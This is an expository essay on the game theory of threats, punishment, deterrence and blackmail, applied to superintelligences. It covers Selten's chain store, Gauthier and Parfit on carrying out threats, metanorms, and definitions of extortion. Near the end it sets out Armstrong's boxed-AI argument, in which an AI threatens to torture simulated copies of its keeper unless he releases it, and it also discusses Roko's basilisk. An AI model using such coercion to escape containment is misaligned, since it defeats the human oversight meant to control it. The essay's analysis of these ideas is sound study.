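The economist Reinhard Selten published the standard example of this problem in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0.

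The chain would like to fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest. But in the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share the market, and the last competitor knows this. Fighting in town 19 therefore can't change what happens in town 20, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. All 20 competitors open shops, and the chain earns 40 instead of the 100 it would have earned if they had stayed out. Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but said he would still fight in the early towns himself and expect it to work.

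In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt about the chain's motives can make deterrence work. Suppose competitors think there is a chance q that the chain always starts a price war. A competitor that opens gains 1 if the chain shares the market and loses 1 if the chain fights, so in the last town the competitor stays out if q is above 1/2.

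In the second-to-last town, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight some of the time, because fighting makes it look like a true fighter. It can fight often enough to raise the total chance of a fight to 2q, and a competitor that then sees a fight will think the chain is exactly 50 per cent likely to be a true fighter. The competitor in this town therefore stays out if q is above 1/4. Each extra town halves this threshold again. With 20 towns to go, a chance of about one in a million that the chain is a true fighter is enough to deter the first competitor. If the chance is one in a thousand, the first 11 competitors stay out.

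A superintelligence that expected many more encounters could also benefit if others were unsure whether it would always punish those who refuse to cooperate. But if others can read its code, they can see whether it would. Its threat would then be credible only if it were willing to punish even in its last encounter.

### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

Philosophers have argued about whether a rational agent could carry out a threat when doing so leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent cooperates and threatens to punish defection, and the threat works 90 per cent of the time. The agent gets 3 when the threat works and −1 when the threat fails and it punishes, so its expected payoff is 2.6. Without the threat, it would defect and get 1, so making a sincere threat is the better plan. But if the other side defects anyway, the agent gets −1 by punishing and 0 by doing nothing.

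Gregory Kavka discussed the nuclear version in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose a nation can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill many innocent people and achieve nothing. Kavka argued that it could be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it. But a rational and morally good leader who knows there would be conclusive reasons not to retaliate can't sincerely intend to. Such a leader might have to corrupt their own character to protect the nation.

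David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), arguing that if it is rational to adopt the threat, it is also rational to carry it out. The agent chose a plan that included punishing in the one case in ten where the threat failed, and it could not have had the plan's benefits otherwise. If the plan was the best one available and the agent has learned nothing that shows it was a mistake, the failure is just bad luck. An updateless agent behaves as Gauthier recommends.

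David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984) that forming an intention and acting on it are separate acts. It can be rational to turn oneself into someone who will later do something irrational, but the later act is still irrational. Lewis also doubted that nuclear deterrence depends on such an intention, because an enemy that can see the weapons can't be confident that nobody will use them. This doubt is less convincing for agents that can read each other's code and check whether a threat would be carried out.

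Gauthier later changed his mind, arguing in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. In the example, an agent that never made the threat would have got 1. Keeping a promise to a partner that has cooperated gives it 3, so it should keep the promise. Carrying out the failed threat gives it −1, so it should not punish. An agent that followed this rule could make credible promises to cooperate, but anyone who understood the rule would ignore its threats.

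Both sides agree that binding oneself in advance can be rational, as they do in the dispute over Newcomb's problem. But if an agent is still free to abandon a threat, a rival can't be sure whether to believe the threat without knowing whether the agent agrees with Lewis or with Gauthier's earlier view.

### Free riding among punishers

Suppose 60 per cent of agents punish defectors and the other 40 per cent cooperate but never punish. While nobody defects, both groups get 3. If one agent in a hundred starts defecting, punishing leaves each punisher with an average of 0.01 less per meeting than the other cooperators. If the more successful strategy spreads, punishers slowly become less common, and once they fall below half, agents gain by defecting. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators can benefit from without punishing anyone themselves.

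A punisher's disadvantage against cooperators who don't punish shrinks towards zero as defectors become rare, which may help punishment survive. A cooperator's disadvantage against a defector stays the same however few defectors there are. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, use this difference to explain how people could have evolved to punish strangers they will never meet again.

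Punishment can also help stabilize cooperation when agents interact only with their neighbours. In a simulation of this from *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, cooperators who punish and cooperators who don't form separate clusters, with defectors in between. The defectors then wipe out the cooperators who don't punish, but lose ground to those who do. Superintelligences spreading out from different stars would also deal mostly with their neighbours, though each might be a single agent rather than an evolving population.

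Another remedy is to punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this in 1986 with simulations of 20 agents. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt and analysed these simulations in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. An agent gains 3 by defecting, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others also has some chance of seeing the defection, and those who see it can give up 2 to make the defector lose 9. Agents differ in how much risk of being seen they will accept and in how often they punish. More successful agents have more offspring, with occasional mutations.

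Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He concluded that cooperation would usually collapse, because agents lost too much by punishing. He then let agents punish anyone they saw ignoring a defection, with the same loss to the punisher and the same effect on the agent punished. Cooperation became established in all five runs.

Galan and Izquierdo ran both versions 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that cooperation collapses in the simpler version. With the extra punishment, cooperation was almost always established after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

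Cooperation collapses partly because the punishment works so well. When everyone punishes, agents defect only if the chance of any given agent seeing them is below about 2.4 per cent. In Axelrod's model, ignoring a defection is exactly as hard to spot as the defection itself, so an agent that sees one of these rare defections can ignore it with little risk of being caught and keep the payoff it would lose by punishing. Agents that are less likely to punish therefore do better and spread. Others then risk more defections, and eventually hardly anyone punishes.

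A stronger temptation to defect can keep cooperation from collapsing. When Galan and Izquierdo increased the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, agents took more risks, so others more often noticed who had failed to punish. Cooperation survived in almost all runs. It collapsed quickly when they cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, which they considered more realistic. In Axelrod's version, an agent can gain at most 3 per round by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

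Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, also replicated and extended Axelrod's model, and their results generally supported his. They found that agents did not need to be as inclined to punish those who let defectors go unpunished as they were to punish defectors. Galan and Izquierdo thought that without a strong link between the two inclinations, agents that followed the rule but left its enforcement to others would take over. So the remedy can work, but whether it does depends on details of a society of superintelligences that nobody could know in advance.

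### Rules that can stabilise anything

A single rule can require agents to punish anyone who breaks it, including anyone who fails to punish. This avoids another regress, in which each rule for punishing non-punishers would need a further rule for punishing those who don't enforce it. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, called strategies that follow such a rule moralistic. They found that these strategies can keep cooperation stable even in large groups if the punishment is severe enough. The same strategies can also stabilise any other behaviour, even if it benefits nobody.

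For example, suppose ten agents follow a rule that each must destroy 2 units of its resources every round. An agent that punishes another still loses 1 unit, and the punished agent loses 4. An agent that breaks the rule saves 2 units but loses 36 when the other nine punish it. An agent that destroys its resources but doesn't punish the rule-breaker saves 1 unit but loses 32 when the remaining eight punish it. Nobody gains by disobeying alone, although all ten would be better off without the rule. The numbers would be similar if the rule required agents to share fairly or give tribute to the oldest member.

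So a universal policy of retaliation could last for a very long time without being good for the agents that follow it. The calculation also doesn't show how such a policy begins. A lone punisher among ten agents would incur losses by punishing the other nine and could inflict a loss of only 4 on each, which wouldn't deter any behaviour worth more than 4 to them. What the policy punished would therefore depend heavily on which agents first formed a large enough group, and they could choose a standard that served themselves. Two groups with different standards would each treat the other as rule-breakers.

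Requiring everyone to punish would also threaten some harmless agents that break the rule, such as one that cooperates with everyone, or a conditional cooperator that withholds cooperation but never attacks. Superintelligences could agree to punish only defectors, but then newcomers would have a reason to cooperate and leave the punishing to others. If the existing punishers had bound themselves permanently, they would not gradually stop punishing as Axelrod's agents did, but they might still become a minority as newcomers arrived.

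### Punishing the wrong agent

So far, punishers have always known who defected. Suppose they mistake a cooperator for a defector with probability e and miss a real defection with probability m. Defecting now increases an agent's chance of punishment by only 1 − e − m from each punisher it meets, so it is worse than cooperating when

4s(1 − e − m) > 2, that is, when s > 1/(2(1 − e − m)).

If both kinds of mistake happen 10 per cent of the time, punishment deters defection only if more than 62.5 per cent of agents are punishers. If both happen 25 per cent of the time, punishment can't deter defection even if everyone punishes.

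Mistakes also hurt the agents that punishment is meant to protect. When two punishers cooperate and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly punishing the other, each loses an average of 0.4 from the other's mistakes and 0.1 from its own, so each gets 2.5 on average instead of 3. If the chance were 40 per cent, each would average 1, the same as if both had defected.

A more forgiving rule would leave some apparent defections unpunished. The next table shows the payoffs when everyone is a punisher and each kind of mistake happens 10 per cent of the time. The payoffs include what the agent loses by carrying out mistaken punishments.

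| Share of apparent defections that agents punish | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 2.50 | 1.30 |
| **70%** | 2.65 | 2.41 |
| **50%** | 2.75 | 3.15 |

The best rule is to punish just over 62.5 per cent of apparent defections, because punishing fewer makes defection worthwhile. This follows Schelling's advice to threaten the smallest chance of punishment that still deters. Forgiveness adds less than 0.2 to a cooperator's payoff here, so it matters little as long as each mistake ends with one punishment.

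A mistaken punishment does much more harm if the victim retaliates. An agent that knows it cooperated will see its punishment as an unprovoked attack. If agents retaliate against 70 per cent of such attacks, one mistake leads to an average of 3.3 punishments, each reducing the two sides' combined payoff by 5. At 90 per cent, the average is ten. If they always retaliate, the punishments never end.

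The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem. Two players that both use tit for tat, which copies the other's last move, get 3 per round if neither makes a mistake. If they occasionally make the wrong move by accident, they average only 2.25 over the long run, no matter how rare the accidents are, because one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. They can get close to 3 by forgiving some defections at random, but they should not forgive more than a third. If they forgive a third, a player that defects once gains 2 and then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, so it breaks even.

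Forgiving at random is safer than always forgiving a first offence, which would let every agent defect once without punishment. Neither helps if the first punishment is irreversible, as when an agent destroys a civilisation by mistake. It would make sense to require much stronger evidence for punishments on that scale, even if some defectors escaped.

### Showing resolve without promising to fight

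An agent might be able to deter attacks without committing to punish them. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky et al., 2026) models a defender that holds a prize a challenger wants. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights if it is resolute, meaning it values the prize enough to fight for it, and otherwise backs down. The challenger can't tell whether the defender is resolute.

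The defender can show resolve by wasting resources, for example on military exercises. Suppose a convincing display would deter two thirds of challengers, and an irresolute defender values the prize at 0.9. Without the display, challengers would attack and the irresolute defender would give up the prize. Faking resolve is therefore worth two thirds of 0.9, or 0.6, to it, so a resolute defender has to waste at least 0.6 to prove that it isn't bluffing.

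Sawada and colleagues let the defender commit to a signalling rule before it learns how resolute it will be. The rule covers only what the defender reveals, leaving it free to fight or back down. Because the rule already prevents bluffing, a display no longer has to reduce the defender's payoff enough to discourage it. If a visible display must reduce the payoff by at least 0.1, a reduction of 0.1 is enough.

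The defender can waste even less by reversing the signal, so that doing nothing indicates resolve. If it is 80 per cent likely to be resolute, it wastes an average of 0.48 without the commitment, 0.08 under a rule that makes the resolute type give the display, and 0.02 under a rule that makes the irresolute type give it. In the model, the reversed rule is better whenever the defender is more likely than not to be resolute.

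The alternative is for the defender to create a penalty for backing down, as when a leader stakes their reputation on a threat. Sawada and colleagues find that a large enough penalty serves the defender better than any wasteful display, because the defender never incurs it. But a large penalty may cause more wars, since an irresolute defender can lock itself into fighting a challenger that nothing would deter. If the defender can create only a small penalty, it will sometimes bluff, and challengers will sometimes attack a resolute defender because they suspect a bluff. The signalling rule is then better for the defender and less likely to lead to war.

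Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce the rule. An irresolute defender would have to reveal its weakness when it would most like to hide it, so it would need a strong commitment to follow the rule. The researchers leave open what happens if the defender can sometimes override the rule. A superintelligence that could bind itself to such a rule might also be able to bind itself to fight, and might prefer to, despite the greater risk of war.

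### Can agents built only to cooperate survive?

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) examines what happens when agents commit to cooperation and nobody punishes those who exploit them. In its model, people play a Prisoner's Dilemma through either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Each person can see which AI the other uses, but not whether the other is selfish or a conditional cooperator.

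Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the same payoffs as here and an extra satisfaction of 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With AI, once conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, some of them choose the moral AI, because other conditional cooperators who see it will cooperate in return.

Selfish people can see it too. If 40 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, 70 per cent of them use the moral AI. Leaving aside the extra satisfaction, conditional cooperators then average about 1.3 and selfish people about 2.1, whereas everyone would get 1 without AI. Cooperation benefits both groups, but selfish people gain more. In the model, preferences that earn more spread through the population, so conditional cooperators become rarer until they make up a sixth of it, at which point nobody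 uses the moral AI.

The moral AI disappears because the people who want it become rarer, which differs from the usual worry that constrained AI systems will be less competitive. If people can see the other side's AI only half the time, the decline stops when conditional cooperators make up a third of the population, because the commitment attracts less cooperation and fewer people adopt it. An AI that occasionally lets its user defect is slightly more attractive, so people keep using it for longer and the decline goes further.

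Punishment could remove the selfish people's advantage. If the moral AI cooperated first and then made defectors lose 4, exploiting it would yield 5 − 4 = 1, no more than mutual defection. But punishing would also lower the payoffs of the AI's users, and those who didn't punish would again do better than those who did.

Ao and Wu also let people refuse to deal with each other after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone, including the selfish, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets 3, so selfish people have no advantage. But the model also has equilibria in which the selfish still do better. Refusal also works only if the other side has to accept it. A superintelligence can refuse to trade with a stronger neighbour but may not be able to avoid a war with it.

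## When does a promise to punish become blackmail?

A superintelligence that cannot avoid its neighbours may still be able to threaten them. It might tell one neighbour, "I will attack you unless you stay out of my star system," and another, "I will attack you unless you give me one of yours." Most people would call the first threat deterrence and the second blackmail, or extortion. In everyday English, blackmail usually involves a secret, but writers on game theory and AI often use the word for any threat meant to get something from its target.

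Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats deterrence and blackmail as the same activity, which he calls coercion. In his model, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept that choice or punish it. The model is the same whether the threatener wants to protect its own property or take someone else's.

### The threat game

Suppose a star system is worth 4 to each side, and carrying out the threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and the target's by 10. The first number in each cell of the next table is the threatener's payoff.

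| | "Give me your system" | "Stay out of my system" |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |
| **Target complies** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses, threatener backs down** | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |
| **Target refuses, threatener attacks** | −1, −10 | −5, −6 |

Without a threat, the target keeps its own system in the first case and seizes the threatener's system in the second. The payoffs on the right are the ones on the left with 4 moved from the threatener to the target. This changes where each side starts but not what it gains or loses by any choice, so rational agents will play both games the same way.

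A target that decides case by case will comply if it believes the threat, because it loses 4 by complying and 10 if it refuses and is attacked. It will comply even if it thinks the chance of an attack is only 41 per cent, since it would then expect to lose 4.1 by refusing. A threatener that foresees this has a reason to make the threat, because it will gain 4. It would have no reason to threaten a target that it expected to refuse, because it would gain nothing, and would lose 1 if it had bound itself to attack.

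Once a target has refused, the threatener would rather back down than attack, so it needs a way to make its threat believable. Ellsberg says the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He adds that actually being irrational also works, and gives Hitler as an example.

A threatener that has bound itself to carry out its threats can profit even if some targets refuse. If a share c of targets comply and it attacks the rest, its average payoff is 4c − (1 − c), which is positive when c is above one fifth.

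### What would have happened otherwise?

Whether a threat tells its target to act or to refrain doesn't separate blackmail from deterrence, because an agent can phrase almost any demand either way. A blackmailer could say, "Refrain from resisting while I take your star system." Strategists do distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means making someone do something, and Slantchev points out that a deterrent threat can be passive.

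Philosophers have mostly looked instead at what would have happened without the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* traces this approach to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Threats and offers have the same form, so a robber and a company selling a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life". On Nozick's account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber is making a threat because his victim would normally keep both money and life. The patient would normally die without the company's drug, so the company is making an offer.

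*Coercive Offers* sets out a version of this test that Steiner proposed in 1975. Let n be the value to the target of what would have happened without the proposal, a the value of accepting it, and b the value of refusing. Then the proposal is:

- an offer if a > b = n;
- a threat if n > a > b;
- a "throffer", a mixture of the two, if a > n > b.

The demand for a star system gives 0 > −4 > −10, and the threat against an invader gives 4 > 0 > −6. Both are threats, so the test doesn't separate blackmail from deterrence. A policy of cooperating with cooperators and punishing everyone else is a throffer because, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the other agent gets 3 by accepting, 1 if both sides simply defect, and −2 if it refuses and the punisher retaliates.

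*Coercive Offers* rejects Steiner's criteria because a proposal can still be an offer even if the target would do better to refuse it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a less attractive offer.

Nozick noticed a more serious problem. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. Judged against what the slave expected, this is an offer, because the slave would have been beaten anyway. A superintelligence could exploit this standard by raiding all its neighbours every century, then agreeing to spare one of them in return for a star system. Its proposal would count as an offer because of its earlier raids.

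The obvious remedy is to ask what the target ought to have had. Nozick proposed that when the expected course of events and the morally required one differ, the baseline should be whichever the target prefers. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer based his whole account on a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than the target ought to be. By this test, the slave owner and the raider are both making threats. The test also distinguishes the two threats over star systems, but only if both sides agree on who owns the systems and how severely an invader deserves to suffer. An invader that loses 10 for trying to take 4 might suffer more than it deserves.

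Opponents often disagree about the baseline for judging what counts as a threat. Stuart Armstrong gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The Americans took it for granted that there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed that a country could put missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. Each side could see the other as the one making threats. Negotiators also try to move the baseline in their own favour, for instance by saying that they would love to be reasonable but can't control their army.

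### Would the threatener gain from the harm itself?

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, instead uses the idea of an unproductive exchange. Suppose your neighbour has a right to put up a hideous building next door and wants to do it. If you pay him not to, you both benefit, because he gives up something he wanted. But if he drew up the plans only so that you would pay him to drop them, the exchange is unproductive. You have bought relief from something that would never have troubled you if such payments were impossible.

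He would let people charge for silence, but only for what they lose by keeping quiet. If an author expects a scandal to add $5,000 to a book's royalties, the author may ask the person involved for $5,000 to leave it out. The author may not ask for $50,000 because the person would pay that much.

A superintelligence that demands a star system fails this test, because it would lose 1 by attacking and has no other reason to do it. But a superintelligence defending its own system would also lose 1 by attacking the invader. Deterrence therefore fails the test too, at least when retaliation can no longer recover anything.

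Nozick's test is also too lenient to threateners who would enjoy or profit from the harm. In *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, Wysocki (2024) describes what he considers a clear case of blackmail, in which a businessman tells a rival, "Pay me $1,000 or I'll take all your customers." But if the businessman would profit from taking the customers, he gives something up by leaving them alone, so under Nozick's test he could charge for doing so. A superintelligence could even rewrite its own goals so that it valued destroying other agents' property, and then demand compensation for not doing so.

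The threatener's motives can be hard to identify, too. Armstrong describes a photographer who happens to catch an adulterous couple in the background of a picture and charges them to suppress it. The fee might be fair. But perhaps only photographers who work near places where couples meet in secret can make a living, and the rest have left the trade. Even if none of those who remain planned to blackmail anybody, couples face the same demands as if they had.

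Wysocki doubts that the test matters morally. He concludes that libertarians should prohibit fraudulent exchanges and allow honest ones, including unproductive ones. By that standard, a superintelligence would be allowed to threaten its neighbours if it was sincere and always kept its word.

### Would the target be better off if threats were impossible?

Armstrong's own definition of extortion compares the outcome with a default in which the threatener does nothing. A threat is extortion if it meets these conditions:

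1. The threatener does best if the target surrenders.
2. The target would rather have the default than surrender.
3. The threatener would rather back down, or never have made the threat, than carry it out.
4. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target ends up worse off than in the default.

The last condition excludes ordinary bargaining, because a seller who threatens to walk away leaves the buyer no worse off than before they met. But a victim of extortion would much prefer that the threatener had never been able to make a credible threat.

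The demand for a star system meets all four conditions, but so does the threat against an invader if the default is a successful invasion. The invader would also have preferred a victim that couldn't threaten it. Armstrong accepts that the definition has nothing to do with fairness. Under some defaults, many boycotts in the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, although the protesters were only demanding fair treatment.

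One could also require that blackmail take something the target would otherwise have kept. Threatening an invader would then not be blackmail, because the invader has not yet seized the system. This condition works well when one side already holds the system, but not when two superintelligences reach an empty star system at about the same time and each threatens to attack unless the other leaves.

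The next table applies four tests to the two threats and to a raider that gains 1 from each raid, inflicts a loss of 10 on its victim, and will spare a victim that gives it 4.

| | Demand for a system | Threat against an invader | Raider's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does refusing leave the target worse off than it expected to be?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Would the threatener lose by doing the harm?** | Yes | Yes | No |
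| **Would the target be better off if threats were impossible?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Would the target be better off if the threatener did not exist?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These tests can't distinguish the first two cases, and three of them treat the raider's fee as an ordinary trade. If the raider couldn't sell its restraint, it would raid, and its victim would lose 10 instead of 4. The word "blackmail" originally covered arrangements much like this one. Hardin explains in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* that it meant the tribute that people on the English side of the border paid to Scottish chieftains to be safe from raids. A chieftain who kept other raiders away was selling a service, but people who paid him only to hold back his own men would have been better off if he hadn't existed.

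A prior rule about who is entitled to what seems to separate deterrence from blackmail. Armstrong thinks having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations once they know it. Superintelligences could use a rule as crude as "each side keeps what it held when the other's light first arrived", if they all used the same one. But they would have to agree on it without talking, and each would have a reason to prefer a rule that gave it more.

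### How punishment encourages blackmail

An agent that punishes those who refuse to cooperate has to define cooperation, and it can choose a definition that favors itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could change its demand from "cooperate with me" to "cooperate while I defect". As in the earlier game tree, a target that decides case by case would still comply, because complying gets it 0 and refusing gets it −2.

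A punisher could make this change gradually. It might first punish anyone who seized its star systems, then anyone who settled nearby without permission, and then anyone who wouldn't help pay for patrolling the area. In the threat game, the target would accept any of these rules as long as obeying lowered its payoff by less than 10.

Other agents might resist if the definition became too self-serving. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* suggests that a consensus on fairness would probably be a kind of average of agents' judgements, since targets have a reason not to make their standards too strict. An average is easy to manipulate, though. If nine agents think all ten should get equal shares and the tenth claims everything, the average gives the tenth 19 per cent instead of 10. The other nine then have a reason to exaggerate their claims as well.

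Agents known to comply also attract more demands. Suppose an agent must use 2 units of resources on weapons before it can threaten anyone, and has bound itself to attack targets that refuse. If a share c of targets comply, the agent expects a net gain when 4c − (1 − c) is more than 2, which requires more than 60 per cent of targets to comply. Each additional target that complies therefore brings more agents closer to arming themselves. A target that gives up 4 to each of three threateners loses 12, which is more than it would have lost by refusing the first, if the other two had then left it alone.

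Threatening punishment to enforce cooperation works only on agents that give in to threats. If every superintelligence obeyed the command to cooperate or suffer, a blackmailer could expect them to obey other commands backed by threats. They could avoid this by giving in only to threats of legitimate punishment, but they would need to agree on what was legitimate.

The methods that make promises credible also make threats credible. Hardware that lets an agent prove it will share its resources can also let it prove that it will attack anyone who doesn't hand over theirs. Binding oneself to a threat may even be more attractive, because an agent doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, whereas it does have to keep a promise.

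In principle, agents could bind themselves in a way that allowed promises and ruled out threats. An agent that followed Gauthier's later rule, for example, would keep its promises but abandon any threat that failed. But it also couldn't deter an invader, so a superintelligence would have good reason to avoid the rule unless its neighbours followed it too.

### Threats on behalf of minds that may never exist

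In Alexander's *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, the elder superintelligence uses a threat to protect the civilisation that will create it. It commits to destroying any superintelligence that would not have spared that civilisation if the elder had not yet existed.

The threat is confusing because it involves two possible histories:

- In the first, the younger machine finds the elder's creators while they are still primitive. It can spare them or destroy them, and the elder does not exist.
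- In the second, the elder already exists and is stronger. It works out what the younger machine would have done in the first history, and destroys it if the answer is "destroy them".

The younger machine objects that beings that don't exist have no leverage. In the first history, the elder isn't there to punish anyone, and in the second, its creators have already done their work, so it has no reason to carry out the threat. The younger machine gives in after the elder cites Parfit's hitchhiker. The elder argues that it is an algorithm, and that what the algorithm would do in the second history can affect whether it comes to exist in the first. It will therefore act as if its choices could help bring it into existence, just as the traveller pays after she has reached town.

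A superintelligence might be right to obey the elder's rule if it doesn't know which history it is in. Suppose it would have to give up a millionth of its resources to spare every young civilisation, and would lose everything if it met a stronger superintelligence that enforced the rule. Then it should obey if it thinks the chance of such a meeting is more than one in a million. This assumes that the civilisations it spares never become dangerous. If they did, it could lose far more by sparing them.

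If the younger machine has already found the primitive civilisation, it knows that it is in the first history, at least as far as those creators are concerned. Only an updateless agent would still spare them for the sake of the second history. The comparison with Parfit's hitchhiker is also imperfect. The driver meets the traveller and can read her face, but the younger machine would have to work out what a superintelligence would threaten if it were ever built by a species that may not yet have writing. If the younger machine never works this out, the threat can't influence it, and the elder gains nothing by being disposed to carry it out.

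Readers of the story also found the threat implausible for practical reasons. One pointed out that any superintelligence considering it already exists, so cases where it doesn't exist are irrelevant to its interests. Carrying out the threat could also be disastrous, because a rival that had spent ages conquering young civilisations might be far richer and might win the war, and the elder's own creators might try to shut it down before it started one. Another reader thought that no sane AI would let another expand if it knew the other had committed to attacking strangers over promises to beings that don't exist.

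The demands of possible minds also conflict. Suppose only one of two intelligent species on neighbouring planets will survive long enough to build a superintelligence. One possible superintelligence would punish anybody who destroyed the first species, and the other would punish anybody who protected it. Let p be the chance of meeting a superintelligence that punishes disobedience to the elder's rule, and q the chance of meeting one that punishes obedience. If either punisher would take everything the younger machine has, and obeying means giving up a millionth of it, the younger machine should obey only if p − q is more than one in a million. If p is three in a million, it should obey when q is zero but not when q is 2.5 in a million.

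The two chances may not be equal. Most superintelligences would want their own creators to survive, so a rule protecting everybody's creators might suit many of them. Far fewer would have a reason to demand that a particular species die out. But the answer depends entirely on how many would fight a war to enforce either demand, and nobody has any evidence about that.

The elder's threat is also hard to classify as deterrence or blackmail. The elder wants to protect its creators from destruction, which sounds like deterrence, but the machine it punishes may never have harmed anyone. The elder also raises its demands as soon as the younger machine agrees. It now wants every system that has or could develop intelligent life left untouched, with no radio signals or probes, and with any large engineering works nearby hidden from view. The younger machine agrees to this too.

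In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander suggests a gentler version. A superintelligence might refuse to join a pact unless the other members had treated its creators kindly. It would not have to attack anyone, and the others would have a reason to want it as a member. But to enforce this condition, it would still have to give up the pact's benefits over something that had already happened, so it would need the same kind of commitment as the elder's.

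### Roko's basilisk

Some readers compared the elder's threat to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the LessWrong user who posted it in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Fear of this punishment is supposed to make people help.

There is little reason to act on this fear. Once the superintelligence exists, it has nothing to gain from the punishment. A commitment to punish could have benefited it only if people had reliably predicted that commitment and would have given in. As one reader of Alexander's story observed, the basilisk has no power over people who ignore it. Humans also can't predict the decisions of a superintelligence that nobody has designed, and a different one might punish those who did help.

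Another reader objected that the threat works only on people who care what happens to copies of themselves. Alexander's 2018 essay describes an idea of Armstrong's that partly answers this. An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it has made a million conscious copies of him, that they are all hearing the same message, and that it will torture them unless he lets it out. If he believes it, he must conclude that he is almost certainly one of the copies, so even a selfish keeper has a reason to obey. But the keeper is dealing with a machine that exists and has told him what it wants, while the basilisk's supposed victims would have to invent both the machine and its demands.

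## Should an agent refuse every threat?

People can safely ignore Roko's basilisk because nobody has built the machine that would punish them. Threats from a neighbour with working weapons are harder to ignore. The main argument for refusing them anyway is that a threatener gains nothing by threatening an agent known never to give in. In the threat game, a threatener that expects a refusal does better not to make the threat, so the target keeps its star system without a fight.

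Giving in encourages more threats, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests may be why many people feel strongly that one should never do it.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) tests this argument with a story he first told in 1984. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller" and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The other can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer". The threat-fulfiller can see this change, so further threats would be pointless.

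Then, by bad luck, the threat-fulfiller forgets for a moment and says he will blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut he has just picked. The threat-ignorer knows that the bomb will go off if he refuses, but he refuses anyway, and they both die.

Parfit was replying to Gauthier's earlier view. Like Lewis, he separates adopting a disposition from acting on it. He accepts that becoming a threat-ignorer may have been rational, but thinks it is plainly irrational to ignore a threat when that means dying over a coconut.

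Under Gauthier's later rule, the threat-ignorer should hand over the coconut if slavery is better than death, since refusing would leave him worse off than if he had never become a threat-ignorer. But a threat-fulfiller who knew his victim followed this rule would never have stopped threatening him. So the rule prevents an agent from credibly resisting the most severe threats.

### The blackmail letter

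Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal with a case in which the threatener doesn't forget. A blackmailer has information that, if published, would do $1,000,000 of damage each to her and her victim. She has written a program to publish it. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

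Carl follows causal decision theory. Nothing he does now can change whether the blackmailer started the program, so he pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Fiona follows functional decision theory, which tells her to consider what would happen if her way of deciding led to paying or to refusing, both in her own choice and in the blackmailer's prediction of it. If it leads to refusing, the blackmailer will foresee this and never start the program. So Fiona refuses, and the blackmailer leaves her alone.

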